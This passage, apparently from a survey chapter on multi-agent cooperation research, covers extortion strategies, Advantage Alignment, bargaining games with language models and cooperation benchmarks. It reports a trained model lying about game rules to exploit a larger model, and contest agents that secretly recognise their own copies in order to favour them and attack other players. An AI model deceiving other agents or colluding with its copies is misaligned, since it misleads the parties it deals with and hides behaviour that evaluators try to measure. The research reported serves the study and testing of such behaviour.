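The random partners don't set an example of cooperation. Take a partner that reacts only to the learner's last move, cooperating with probability a after cooperation and b after defection. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by 1 point now and raises it by 2(a − b) on average in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if a exceeds b by more than one half. When a and b are random, that happens one time in eight. The learner should therefore defect against most such partners, and partly trained agents did defect often once their partner turned out not to resemble tit-for-tat.

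### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Training against random partners teaches an agent to work out how its partner plays and find the best reply within a single episode. Weis and colleagues call this an in-context best response. The network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts only through its memory of the game so far.

To see how this leads to cooperation, they ran the steps one at a time. They first trained an agent against random strategies only, and it quickly found the best reply to several fixed strategies. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, making cooperation just worthwhile for its partner while keeping the larger share. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012.

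A simple extorter cooperates with probability r after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always defects earns nothing after the first round. One that always cooperates pays 1 point a round and gets back 2r:

| How often the extorter returns cooperation (r) | Extorter's points a round | Cooperating partner's points a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
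| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

As long as r is above one half, cooperating is the partner's best reply, and an agent that is good at finding best replies will accept the bad deal. In the experiment, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 points a round from its frozen victim, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The predictive extorter earned about 0.9, less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation but still more than its victim earned.

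Finally, Weis and colleagues let two extorters train against each other. In the simplified version, two agents with r = 0.8 do badly at first, because each one's chance of cooperating falls by a fifth every round. But because each agent's partner rewards cooperation, one more cooperative move gives up 1 point and brings back 1.6 on average in the next round, so training pushes both agents to cooperate more. Once both always return cooperation, neither benefits from going back to extortion, since withholding one cooperative move gains 1 point and loses 2.

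The trained agents behaved much like this. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the episode, and the weight updates then carried the change into later episodes. The predictive agents ended up cooperating. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five seeds they later fell back into defection.

In the mixed pool, the random partners keep the learners adaptive and therefore open to extortion, while the learners' attempts to extort one another end in cooperation. This suggests why cooperation breaks down when partners are labeled. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a fixed policy for that case, and extortion doesn't work against a policy that doesn't adapt.

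Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, had found the same sequence with two separate types of agent. Their naive learners updated their policies after every batch of games. Their learning-aware agents had a memory that spanned many batches, so they could see how their moves changed the naive learners. Groups containing both types learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. In Weis and colleagues' pool, every learning agent does both, adapting quickly through its memory and slowly through its weights.

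Extortion can still leave the victim better off. In a two-player version of Clean Up, the learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning, but those partners earned more than they did alongside agents trained by rival methods. In the table above, too, a partner that accepts 0.6 points a round earns more than one stuck in mutual defection.

### What an adaptive agent can hide from a test

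An agent can find the best reply to every fixed co-player in a test and still earn less than a co-player that trained against it. Scores that reward best replies won't reveal this. Against an extorter with r = 0.8, steady cooperation is the best reply, so Best Response Proximity would give the agent a perfect score even though its partner earned twice as much.

To find the weakness, the tester has to pair the agent with an exploiter and compare both players' returns with the payoff for mutual cooperation. An agent that earns well below that payoff while its opponent earns well above it has given in to extortion.

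Against an extorter whose strategy is fixed, tit-for-tat scores much lower than an agent that always cooperates. Over 100 rounds with r = 0.8, the agent that always cooperates earns about 60 points and the extorter about 120. Tit-for-tat answers every defection with its own, so cooperation dies out, and it earns about 8 points and the extorter about 11. An extorter that is still learning will discover that it earns most against tit-for-tat by cooperating fully, and both can then earn close to 100. Because tests with fixed extorters favour compliant agents and tests with learning ones favour firm agents, the tester should run both if the agent may meet both kinds.

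Weis and colleagues measured cooperation between learners that had trained together, and drew their random test strategies from the training distribution. The extorter was the only co-player unlike anything in an agent's training, and the frozen agent did badly against it. How a learner from one run would treat a learner from another is still unknown.

These agents are also likely to exploit strangers who always cooperate, because defecting is the best reply to them. Their cooperation depends on the partner's willingness to retaliate, so a partner's cooperation alone isn't enough. The last few rounds are worth checking separately because every game lasted exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues consider that long enough for such small networks to treat the game as endless, but a more capable agent might learn to defect at the end.

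### The Advantage Alignment update

The mixed pool changes the agent's partners but not the training algorithm. Advantage Alignment, which did well in Commons Harvest, adds a term to the algorithm. The term multiplies how well the game has gone for the agent by how much an action helps the partner.

Duque and colleagues derive it from two assumptions about the partner. One is that the partner learns to maximise its own return. The other is that it chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their expected return. An agent can then influence such a partner by changing what the partner's actions are worth. The product of the two factors has four cases:

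| The agent's results so far | An action that helps the partner | An action that harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely |
| Worse than expected | Becomes less likely | Becomes more likely |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting on a cooperating partner gains the agent 2 points and lowers the partner's payoff by 3. Leaving later rounds aside, ordinary training therefore favours defection by 2. The extra term shifts the comparison towards cooperation by 3βγS, where S is the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the term. If β is 1, γ is 0.9 and S is 1, the shift is 2.7, which favours cooperation by 0.7. If S is −1 instead, defection is favoured by 4.7.

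S is zero in the first round, so the term has no effect then. An agent learns to cooperate in that round only if its partner has started to reciprocate and the later rewards make up for the risk.

Training uses both players' advantages and so requires information about both players' rewards, but the finished policy requires neither. Duque and colleagues tested finished agents without further training in a small version of Coins. The agents cooperated with their own kind and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects couldn't exploit them.

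### Trust-and-Split

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted the method to language models and designed a bargaining game to test it. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the demands total more than ten, each player gets a share in proportion to its demand. The hands and demands then become public, so a player can catch a lie and respond in later rounds.

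Each player holds the winning hand half the time. If both play fair, asking for all the coins when they hold it and for none when they don't, each averages 50 points a round. If both are greedy and always ask for everything, each averages 27.5. A greedy player facing a fair one averages 52.5, and the fair player averages 25. The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but greed raises a player's own average by only 2.5 points and lowers its partner's by 25. Fair play is worthwhile if it raises the partner's chance of playing fair in the next round by more than about 10 percentage points.

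Despite this small temptation, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all drifted to greedy play in Trust-and-Split and two other games when Piche and colleagues trained them on their own rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers labelled the moves A and B and left out the game's name so that a model couldn't simply recognise it.

The Trust-and-Split comparison includes defectors trained on individual rewards, cooperators trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and a third group trained with Advantage Alignment. All were versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, trained with eight seeds. The table gives average points per round, with the partner's score second where two numbers appear.

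| Agent | With itself | With a summed-reward agent | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Defector | 27.5 | 50.6 / 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 / 37.1 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

The summed-reward agents were naive cooperators. They earned nearly the maximum when playing each other, but against defectors they earned less than the 25 points a fair player earns. They must therefore have asked for fewer than ten coins in some rounds when they held the winning hand.

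The aligned agents lost little to defectors. An agent that played fair for one round and then demanded everything would earn 27.3 to the defector's 30.0, close to the scores in the table. A stranger scored higher by cooperating with an aligned agent (37.1) than by defecting (30.0), but with a summed-reward agent it scored slightly higher by defecting (50.6 vs. 49.9). The aligned agents' advantage here is modest, because their scores varied by 6 to 10 points between seeds in the matches with cooperators and with themselves.

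They also took somewhat more than a fair share from partners that never retaliate. The same happened in Split No-Comm, a version with several kinds of item, known values and no messages, where the aligned agents earned 134 points to an unconditional cooperator's 103. Against a defector, they earned 82 to its 87, while the unconditional cooperator earned 68 to the defector's 142.

In Split No-Comm and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperators and defectors followed hand-written rules and had played no part in the training. In Trust-and-Split, they came from separate training runs, so the aligned agents hadn't met them. But all three groups started from the same base model and saw the same instructions, which probably gave them a similar way of writing messages. A cooperator built on another model might phrase its offers differently, and these results don't show how an aligned agent would respond.

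The self-play scores are even weaker evidence about cooperation with strangers, because Piche and colleagues paired each aligned agent with an aligned partner from the same training run. The scores therefore don't cover meetings between reciprocators from different runs, where brittle reciprocators fail.

### Learners trained against a frozen model

The most demanding co-players were learners that trained against a frozen agent. Piche and colleagues first froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, and trained a small Qwen agent to maximize its own reward against it in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their scores kept growing.

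The learner's method included lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. The larger model went along with this. It reasoned about the arithmetic of the split but didn't consider whether its partner might be deceiving it. Similar tactics worked on GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, though in a single run. Both models date from 2025 and were working at low reasoning effort, so newer models, or the same ones at higher effort, may be harder to fool.

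When the experimenters froze an aligned agent instead, the learner couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate. Cooperation was the learner's best reply because the aligned agent punishes greed and returns to fair play when its partner does. The adaptive agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma failed this test. The learner trained against the aligned agent was a small model trained by one method, so a stronger opponent might still find a weakness.

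The aligned agents also trained with a partner pool, playing half of their games against saved earlier copies of themselves. Without those copies, three runs in Split No-Comm ended at the greedy level (83 points, compared with 111 for the full method), while scores in Trust-and-Split hardly changed. With the copies but without the Advantage Alignment term, every run turned greedy.

Weis and colleagues also gave half of the training games to other partners, and that was enough for ordinary learning to reach cooperation. The different results may come from the partners in each pool. Some random strategies reward cooperation and others punish it, so a learner gains by working out which kind it faces. Copies of an agent that is drifting towards greed are mostly greedy, and an agent that demands everything does well enough against all of them. But the games and networks also differed, and nobody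 has tried the random pool in Trust-and-Split.

### Where the aligned agents fall short

Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned the defectors' 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46, so the reported average of 41.6 falls between the two groups. The greedy play came with a general breakdown of training. The probabilities used in training drifted away from those the model had used to generate its text, and the models then often ignored the required answer format. A developer would notice and discard such runs. A tester judging the method should count them, but one judging a particular agent should test that agent alone.

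The method has worked only in Qwen models. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs diverged after roughly 400 steps and the outputs became malformed. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so tuning might fix this. The method also needs a carefully chosen β, the weight on the extra term. A small β leaves the agent greedy, while with a large one the agent can raise the term by doing badly itself and then harming its partner, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

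All three games have two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, from 2026, gives a formula for more. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds up the term over all the co-players:

A^i_t + βγ × Σ_{j≠i} (Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) × A^i_k) × A^j_t

Here A^i is the agent's advantage and A^j is that of co-player j. The inner sum, which measures how the game has gone for the agent, is the same for every co-player. If one free rider among four partners worsens the agent's results, the extra term pushes the agent to stop helping all four. The agent may still learn to single out the free rider, because it can see who did what, but the term doesn't train it to. Strict reciprocators have the same problem in the public-goods game, where one free rider ends everybody's cooperation. The method's good results in seven-player Commons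 Harvest suggest that this problem doesn't always make the method fail.

### Reciprocity without a varied pool

Morri and colleagues aim for conditional cooperation without training against varied partners. Their method, reciprocal Q-augmentation, teaches an agent a cooperative policy and a hostile one. To support both policies, a model of the partner predicts how the partner would respond to each move the agent might make.

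The agent decides when to switch by keeping a running tally:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + δ_t)

δ_t is the value the agent would have expected if its own cooperative policy had been playing the partner's seat, minus the value of what the partner really did. Moves that turn out better than expected reduce the tally, so an occasional slip does no lasting damage. When G passes a threshold, the agent punishes its partner and resets the tally to zero. A partner with an unfamiliar way of cooperating won't trigger punishment as long as its moves are worth about as much to the agent.

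Morri and colleagues tested two versions of the switching agent with a selfish partner that was learning by PPO. One version had learned both policies in self-play and stayed frozen, so the partner was a stranger to it. The other learned both policies while playing with that partner, so it was not tested with a stranger.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, one of the games, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2 points, and the other earns it minus 2. Each player can gain by naming one less than the other until both name 2, although they would earn 20 points in total if both named 10. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14 ± 4 points. A PPO agent and the frozen agent earned a total of 19.3 ± 1.7, while a PPO agent and the learning agent earned 16.8 ± 2.9.

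The frozen agent thus did at least as well with a stranger as the learning version did with its own training partner. But these results are averages over the last five episodes, after the PPO agent had adapted to the switching agent throughout its training, so they aren't zero-shot.

In the small version of Clean Up, the switching agent tried to zap its PPO partner about 60,000 times over the whole of training, compared with 11,000 attempts when cooperative agents of the same type trained together. The PPO agent cleaned somewhat more than it did with another PPO agent (189 units of dirt against 160), but the pair earned no more than when the switching agent only cooperated. Punishing a poor cleaner also removes a cleaner from the river, because a zapped player can do nothing for five rounds.

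## Testing language-model agents among strangers

Most language-model agents never train on the games testers put them in. A developer takes a model that somebody else trained on general text, adds instructions and some code, and deploys it among people and other agents. A tester can therefore try the same agent in many different games without retraining it. But the model's training text probably included descriptions of some of those games and the standard strategies for playing them.

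### The Concordia contest

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied the Melting Pot protocol to language-model agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* announcement lists the skills the contest was meant to test, including promise-keeping, reciprocity, compromise and sanctioning. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

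Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Contestants wrote only the scaffold, the code that turns the agent's observations into prompts for the model. A scaffold might store memories, do arithmetic, or prompt the model to guess the other players' aims before it acts. The agent states its action in ordinary language, and a "game master", also a language model, determines what happens next. The organisers also gave each agent a character with memories and a personality, which contestants couldn't see in advance.

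Before the contest began, the organisers tagged each of the five games with the skills they expected it to demand:

| Game | What the players do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Agree with friends on a pub, though tastes differ and pubs may close | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
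| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike or earn wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

For the final, the organisers ran the agents in 14 scenarios that contestants hadn't seen. The average score was 0.426 out of 1, though in one scenario the average was close to 0.9. Only five entries scored clearly higher than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent", and most did about as well as the baseline or worse.

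The scaffolds varied widely. The eventual winner looked for common ground between the other players while tracking its own expected profit. Another entry, Secret AIgent, tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, much as the handshake agent does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This could raise its score even in a test with strangers, because in resident mode most of the players are copies of the agent. Secret AIgent still finished 20th of 26 under Elo.

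### The regression on tags

To find out which skills the agents lacked, the organisers fitted a Beta regression, a statistical model for scores between 0 and 1. In simplified form, it is

logit(μ_as) = α + Σ_k (β_k + b_ak) × x_sk

μ_as is the expected score of agent a in scenario s, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). x_sk is 1 if the scenario carries tag k and 0 otherwise. β_k is tag k's average effect, and b_ak is how far agent a departs from that average. For example, a tag with a coefficient of −0.6 would lower an expected score of 0.50 to about 0.35.

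The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of five abilities required, which were persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour. A conditional cooperator needs abilities that match two of these. The organisers define convention following as adopting the norms that emerge in a group, and discouraging antisocial behaviour as recognising and punishing players who don't cooperate. A second analysis, which estimated each agent's separate abilities, linked the top entries' lead over the baseline mainly to persuasion, and the lowest scores to a weak ability to discourage antisocial behaviour.

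The tags were a form of pre-registration, so the organisers couldn't choose them to fit the results. But they tagged whole games, and five games are few for estimating eight effects. Coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination, so the scores can't show which of the three made that game hard. Persuasion appears in every game except Haggling, so its estimated effect depends on how Haggling compares with four games that differ from it in many other ways.

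Another complication is that co-players can make the theoretical maximum unreachable, and the resulting low scores then appear in the regression as effects of the tags. The organisers take the negative effects as a sign that the benchmark measures cooperation skills. They may be right, but games that were hard for other reasons would also produce negative effects.

### What one small model can show

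Every team in the contest used the same model, Gemma 2 9B, so richer teams could not win by using a better one, and differences between entries come from the scaffolds. Most scaffolds failed to beat the baseline, which is reasonable evidence that scaffolds alone did little for this model.

The contest is weak evidence about language models in general. Gemma 2 sometimes produced output unrelated to the task, and contestants complained that agents said one thing and then did another. A low score may reflect such confusion more than unwillingness to cooperate. Larger models than Gemma 2 were available even in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

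The agents in the contest also apparently shared an underlying model with the strangers they met. The organisers say that rerunning the evaluation requires access only to Gemma 2, which suggests that the background players and the game master used it too. Agents with different scaffolds but the same underlying model are likely to phrase offers in similar ways and misread the same situations. An agent that copes well with such partners may still struggle with one built on another model.

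Several contestants scored much higher in development than in the final, and overfitting may not be the only reason. Contestants said that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their baselines.

Selecting agents by their scores could have widened the gap further. Teams could submit once a day and see their scores, and contestants made 878 submissions in all. If a team submits 30 equally good agents and the scores vary by chance, the highest score will typically be about two standard deviations above the average. That agent's final score will then probably be lower, even if it hasn't overfitted.

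### Newer models in one-shot dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models without custom scaffolds: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas against one another and against copies of themselves:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player defects
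- a three-player public-goods game in which each point contributed returns half a point to every player
- the Traveler's Dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5
- a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds

In a single round, the five newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game, where it contributed in only about a fifth of cases.

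This lowered GPT-4o's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that always defects earns 1 point against each defector, including its own copy, and an average of 2 points against a partner that cooperates half the time. Its average over the six match-ups is 1.17 points, which is what GPT-5.2 and the non-reasoning Gemini earned. GPT-4o averaged 0.72, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

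Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. In two others, each player met a new partner every round and saw the partner's record. A fourth version let players hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew in advance, and a fifth let them sign contracts with side payments. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

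The table gives the average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| Rules | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
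| New partners, with longer chains of records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Incentives don't fully explain these differences. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in each later round if cooperation ends. With an 80 percent chance that the game continues after each round, the expected future loss is 4 points. The public-goods game has the same ratio of loss to gain, and in the Traveler's Dilemma undercutting a partner gains 1 point and risks 12. The models still did far better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the other two games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that its simplicity helped, or that it was overrepresented in the models' training text.

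### New partners every round

The models did worst in the versions with changing partners, which come closest to a test with strangers. A record of a partner's past moves lets a player cooperate with those who have cooperated before, as people do when they rely on reputation. The models used these records mainly to punish. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

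This looks like half of conditional cooperation, but timing may also explain it. Players lack a record only in the first round, so the comparison mixes the effect of the record with the effect of time. If the models became warier after meeting defectors, they would treat a cooperator in a later round worse than an unknown player in the first, even if the cooperator's record helped. A tester could separate the two effects by giving some players a blank record in later rounds.

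Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earn most. At each step, they multiplied each model's share of the population by e^(0.1 × its payoff) and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. After 1,000 steps, the average payoff had risen to 0.99 or more with repetition, mediators or contracts, but had fallen to 0.02 in the one-round games.

The high figures are encouraging about the rules but offer little evidence of how agents play with strangers. If one model consistently earns 0.2 points more than another, the ratio of their shares grows by a factor of about 485 million over 1,000 steps. The process can therefore remove nearly all models that play differently, so the survivors mostly meet partners that suit them. The averages in the table are a better guide for an agent that will meet all kinds of partners.

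### Why another model seemed too cooperative

The near-universal defection in CoopEval is hard to reconcile with the Trust-and-Split experiments, where a small trained model learned to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. CoopEval didn't include GPT-OSS-120B, so the models may behave differently, but differences between the tests could also explain the discrepancy.

The number of rounds matters most. In CoopEval's one-round games, a player has no later rounds to consider and is prompted to maximise its total points, so defection is the correct choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust-and-Split lasts ten rounds, which gives a player good reason to start fairly. Models that defected in a single round of CoopEval also mostly cooperated when the Prisoner's Dilemma was repeated.

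Communication also matters. CoopEval's basic games have no messages, and the prompt lists every payoff, so a co-player can't mislead the model. In Trust-and-Split, GPT-OSS-120B lost points because it believed a lie, which is a different weakness from being too generous. It also faced an opponent trained specifically against it, whereas the models in CoopEval played one another without further training.

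CoopEval's results with contracts show that a model can defect in one setting and be too accommodating in another. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player earns when everyone cooperates. Claude's result varied widely over only three repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A direct test would have one model play one-round and repeated versions of the same game, each with and without messages.

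### The fishing village and its newcomer

An older test puts language models in charge of a shared resource. In GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. The group's sustainable catch is

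f(t) = max{x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

where h(t) is the stock in month t. With a full lake, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 each, and the lake will refill.

Each model controlled all five players in three versions of the game, with five runs of each version. Most models emptied the lake within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent).

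Piatti and colleagues then tested how well agreements among GPT-4o agents held up when a stranger joined. Four agents had three months to agree on how to share the resource before the newcomer arrived. It knew nothing of what had happened and was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. With the newcomer, the resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 to 35 tons, out of a possible 120. In one of the runs where the resource survived, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and cut back after the others talked to it.

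This resembles a resident scenario with one greedy visitor, except that the visitor was another copy of GPT-4o with a different prompt. Only three fewer runs survived, so the smaller catch is stronger evidence of harm.

Piatti and colleagues also added a "universalization" prompt, which asks the agent to consider what would happen if everybody acted as it does. Melting Pot's universalization mode uses the same idea to fill the seats, while this prompt gives it to the agent as an instruction. The groups' resources lasted significantly longer with the prompt. Besides the moral idea, the prompt gives the agent the result of a calculation, namely how much everyone can take before the stock starts to shrink. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses GovSim to test coordination between agents, leaves the prompt out for this reason. It also removes the monthly discussion, so agents have to infer one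 another's intentions from past catches.

Later work suggests that only some models needed the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiments with three runs per setup. Large models sustained the fish stock with or without the prompt, and smaller ones failed without it. GovSim remains in use, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026), a study of self-governance.

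Curvo and colleagues also mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini agents in one village, in ratios of four to one and two to three. They report that stronger models can lead weaker ones to behave more like them. This is encouraging for cooperation between strangers, but the agents could talk every month, and Trust-and-Split showed that a partner can also use talk to mislead.

### When the model already knows the game

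A language model may do well in a famous game because its training data included the test material, or something close to it, along with the textbook answer. Researchers call this problem contamination. It can make a model look more or less cooperative, since textbooks recommend defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and praise tit-for-tat in the repeated game.

The simplest remedy is to remove the familiar names. CoopEval calls the moves A0 and A1, never names the game and states the payoffs in plain sentences. But a model may still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from the pattern of payoffs alone.

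Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how much names matter when a model reads a strategy's code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. They then removed the comments and replaced the programs' names, and finally scrambled every identifier.

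The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 87.6 percent right with the original code, 88.0 percent with masked names and 84.2 percent with scrambled code. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 75.1 to 65.6 percent when it reasoned step by step about the scrambled code. The stronger models evidently relied little on names. But scrambling doesn't change the programs' logic, so a model that had seen the library in training might still recognise some of the programs.

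Contamination affects the co-players too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that tit-for-tat is heavily represented in training data, so a model tested against it faces a familiar strategy. The Concordia organisers have published their games, evaluation scripts and many entries, so newer models may have been trained on the once-hidden scenarios. Rerunning the contest with a current model would require new scenarios.

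Testers can also hide the game behind a story. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between a green project and a blue one. The story did not fully hide the game, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each cited tit-for-tat as the basis for their choice in sample explanations.

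A better check is to keep the story and change the payoffs so that the right answer changes. De Melo and colleagues did this with a "harmony game", in which cooperating always gives a higher payoff than defecting. A model that only matches the story to a familiar dilemma will sometimes defect. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated about 60 percent of the time. The three newer ones cooperated every time, though each was run only once per condition.

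### Scripted extortionists and generous partners

In the main experiment of that study, published in October 2026, the newer models played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with scripted partners they had never met. Each player earned 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. If one defected while the other cooperated, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. Some partners played an extortion strategy. The others played a generous strategy that always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection.

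Before the first round, the models were told whether the partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, they received a picture of the partner's facial expression. Each model played 180 games, ten for each of the 18 combinations.

The models cooperated with generous partners in 91 percent of rounds and with extortionists in 18 percent. Reputation had a smaller effect, with 62 percent cooperation for partners with a good reputation and 42 percent for those with a bad one. A stranger with an undeserved good reputation could therefore gain some extra cooperation, at least until its behaviour showed otherwise. Facial expressions had no significant overall effect on the newer models, although they had influenced the older ones.

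Unlike the adaptive agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of Weis and colleagues, these models didn't give in to extortion. They probably scored lower by holding out, because the scripted partners couldn't learn to offer a better deal. De Melo and colleagues list the fixed scripts as a limitation and call for tests against opponents that adapt.

In the last round, round 20, the models differed in ways the averages did not show. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner's reputation was good, but otherwise its choice varied, partly with the partner's expression.

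One round in 20 changes a cooperation rate by only 5 percentage points, so a tester who looked only at the average could easily miss this difference in the last round. A partner that knew which model it faced could exploit the difference. Against Claude, defecting in the last round would earn the partner 7 points instead of 5 and leave Claude with 2. Against GPT-5.2, defecting would earn the partner 3 points instead of 2. If the partner expected both players to defect in the last round, it would have less reason to cooperate in round 19.

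## How a high score can mislead

A high average score can hide uncooperative behaviour that goes beyond one odd round. The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot Contest set out to reward agents that cooperate with strangers. In one of the four games, the winning team's agents first worked out which players were their own copies, and then hunted the others.

### The contest and its winner

More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part in the contest. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* announcement, agents would have to cooperate to earn a high return, for example by punishing defectors or settling on outcomes that are good for the whole group. Each team submitted agents for four games. Three were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma on a map. The fourth, Territory: Rooms, puts nine players in separate rooms, where they earn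 points by claiming walls. They can also break through walls and shoot one another, and a player who dies does not return.

AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, published the scoring rules. In each scenario, an entry scored 0 if its focal return matched that of the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline and 1 if it matched that of the best. Entries could score below 0 or above 1. The organisers averaged each entry's scores within each game and then across the four games.

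On the 51 hidden scenarios of the final, eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1, as Trivedi and colleagues report.

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for each game instead of training agents, and improved the rules by watching where they failed. In Territory, each of its agents began by turning on the spot and firing the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent treated it as a background player. An agent could see only about four of the eight other players at the start, so two teammates who met later also fired the beam at first sight. Any player that fired it more than eight times had to be a background player, because a teammate had only eight others to signal to.

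The agents then attacked any background players within reach, staying out of the line of fire and striking during the delay after a background player had fired. This strategy resembles that of the handshake agent in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Clean Up, the winner's agents walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest only picked apples. A cleaner switched to picking apples once it had recently seen two or three other players in the water. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents followed cruder rules. They preferred red items, which stand for defection, and did not try to find out who their partners were.

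Other teams had the same idea. Trivedi and colleagues describe the methods of five leading teams in detail. Three of the five built some way of recognising teammates, and a fourth wanted to:

- The agents of monkey_king lined up at the river in Clean Up by step 30, then divided the work according to how many teammates had arrived.
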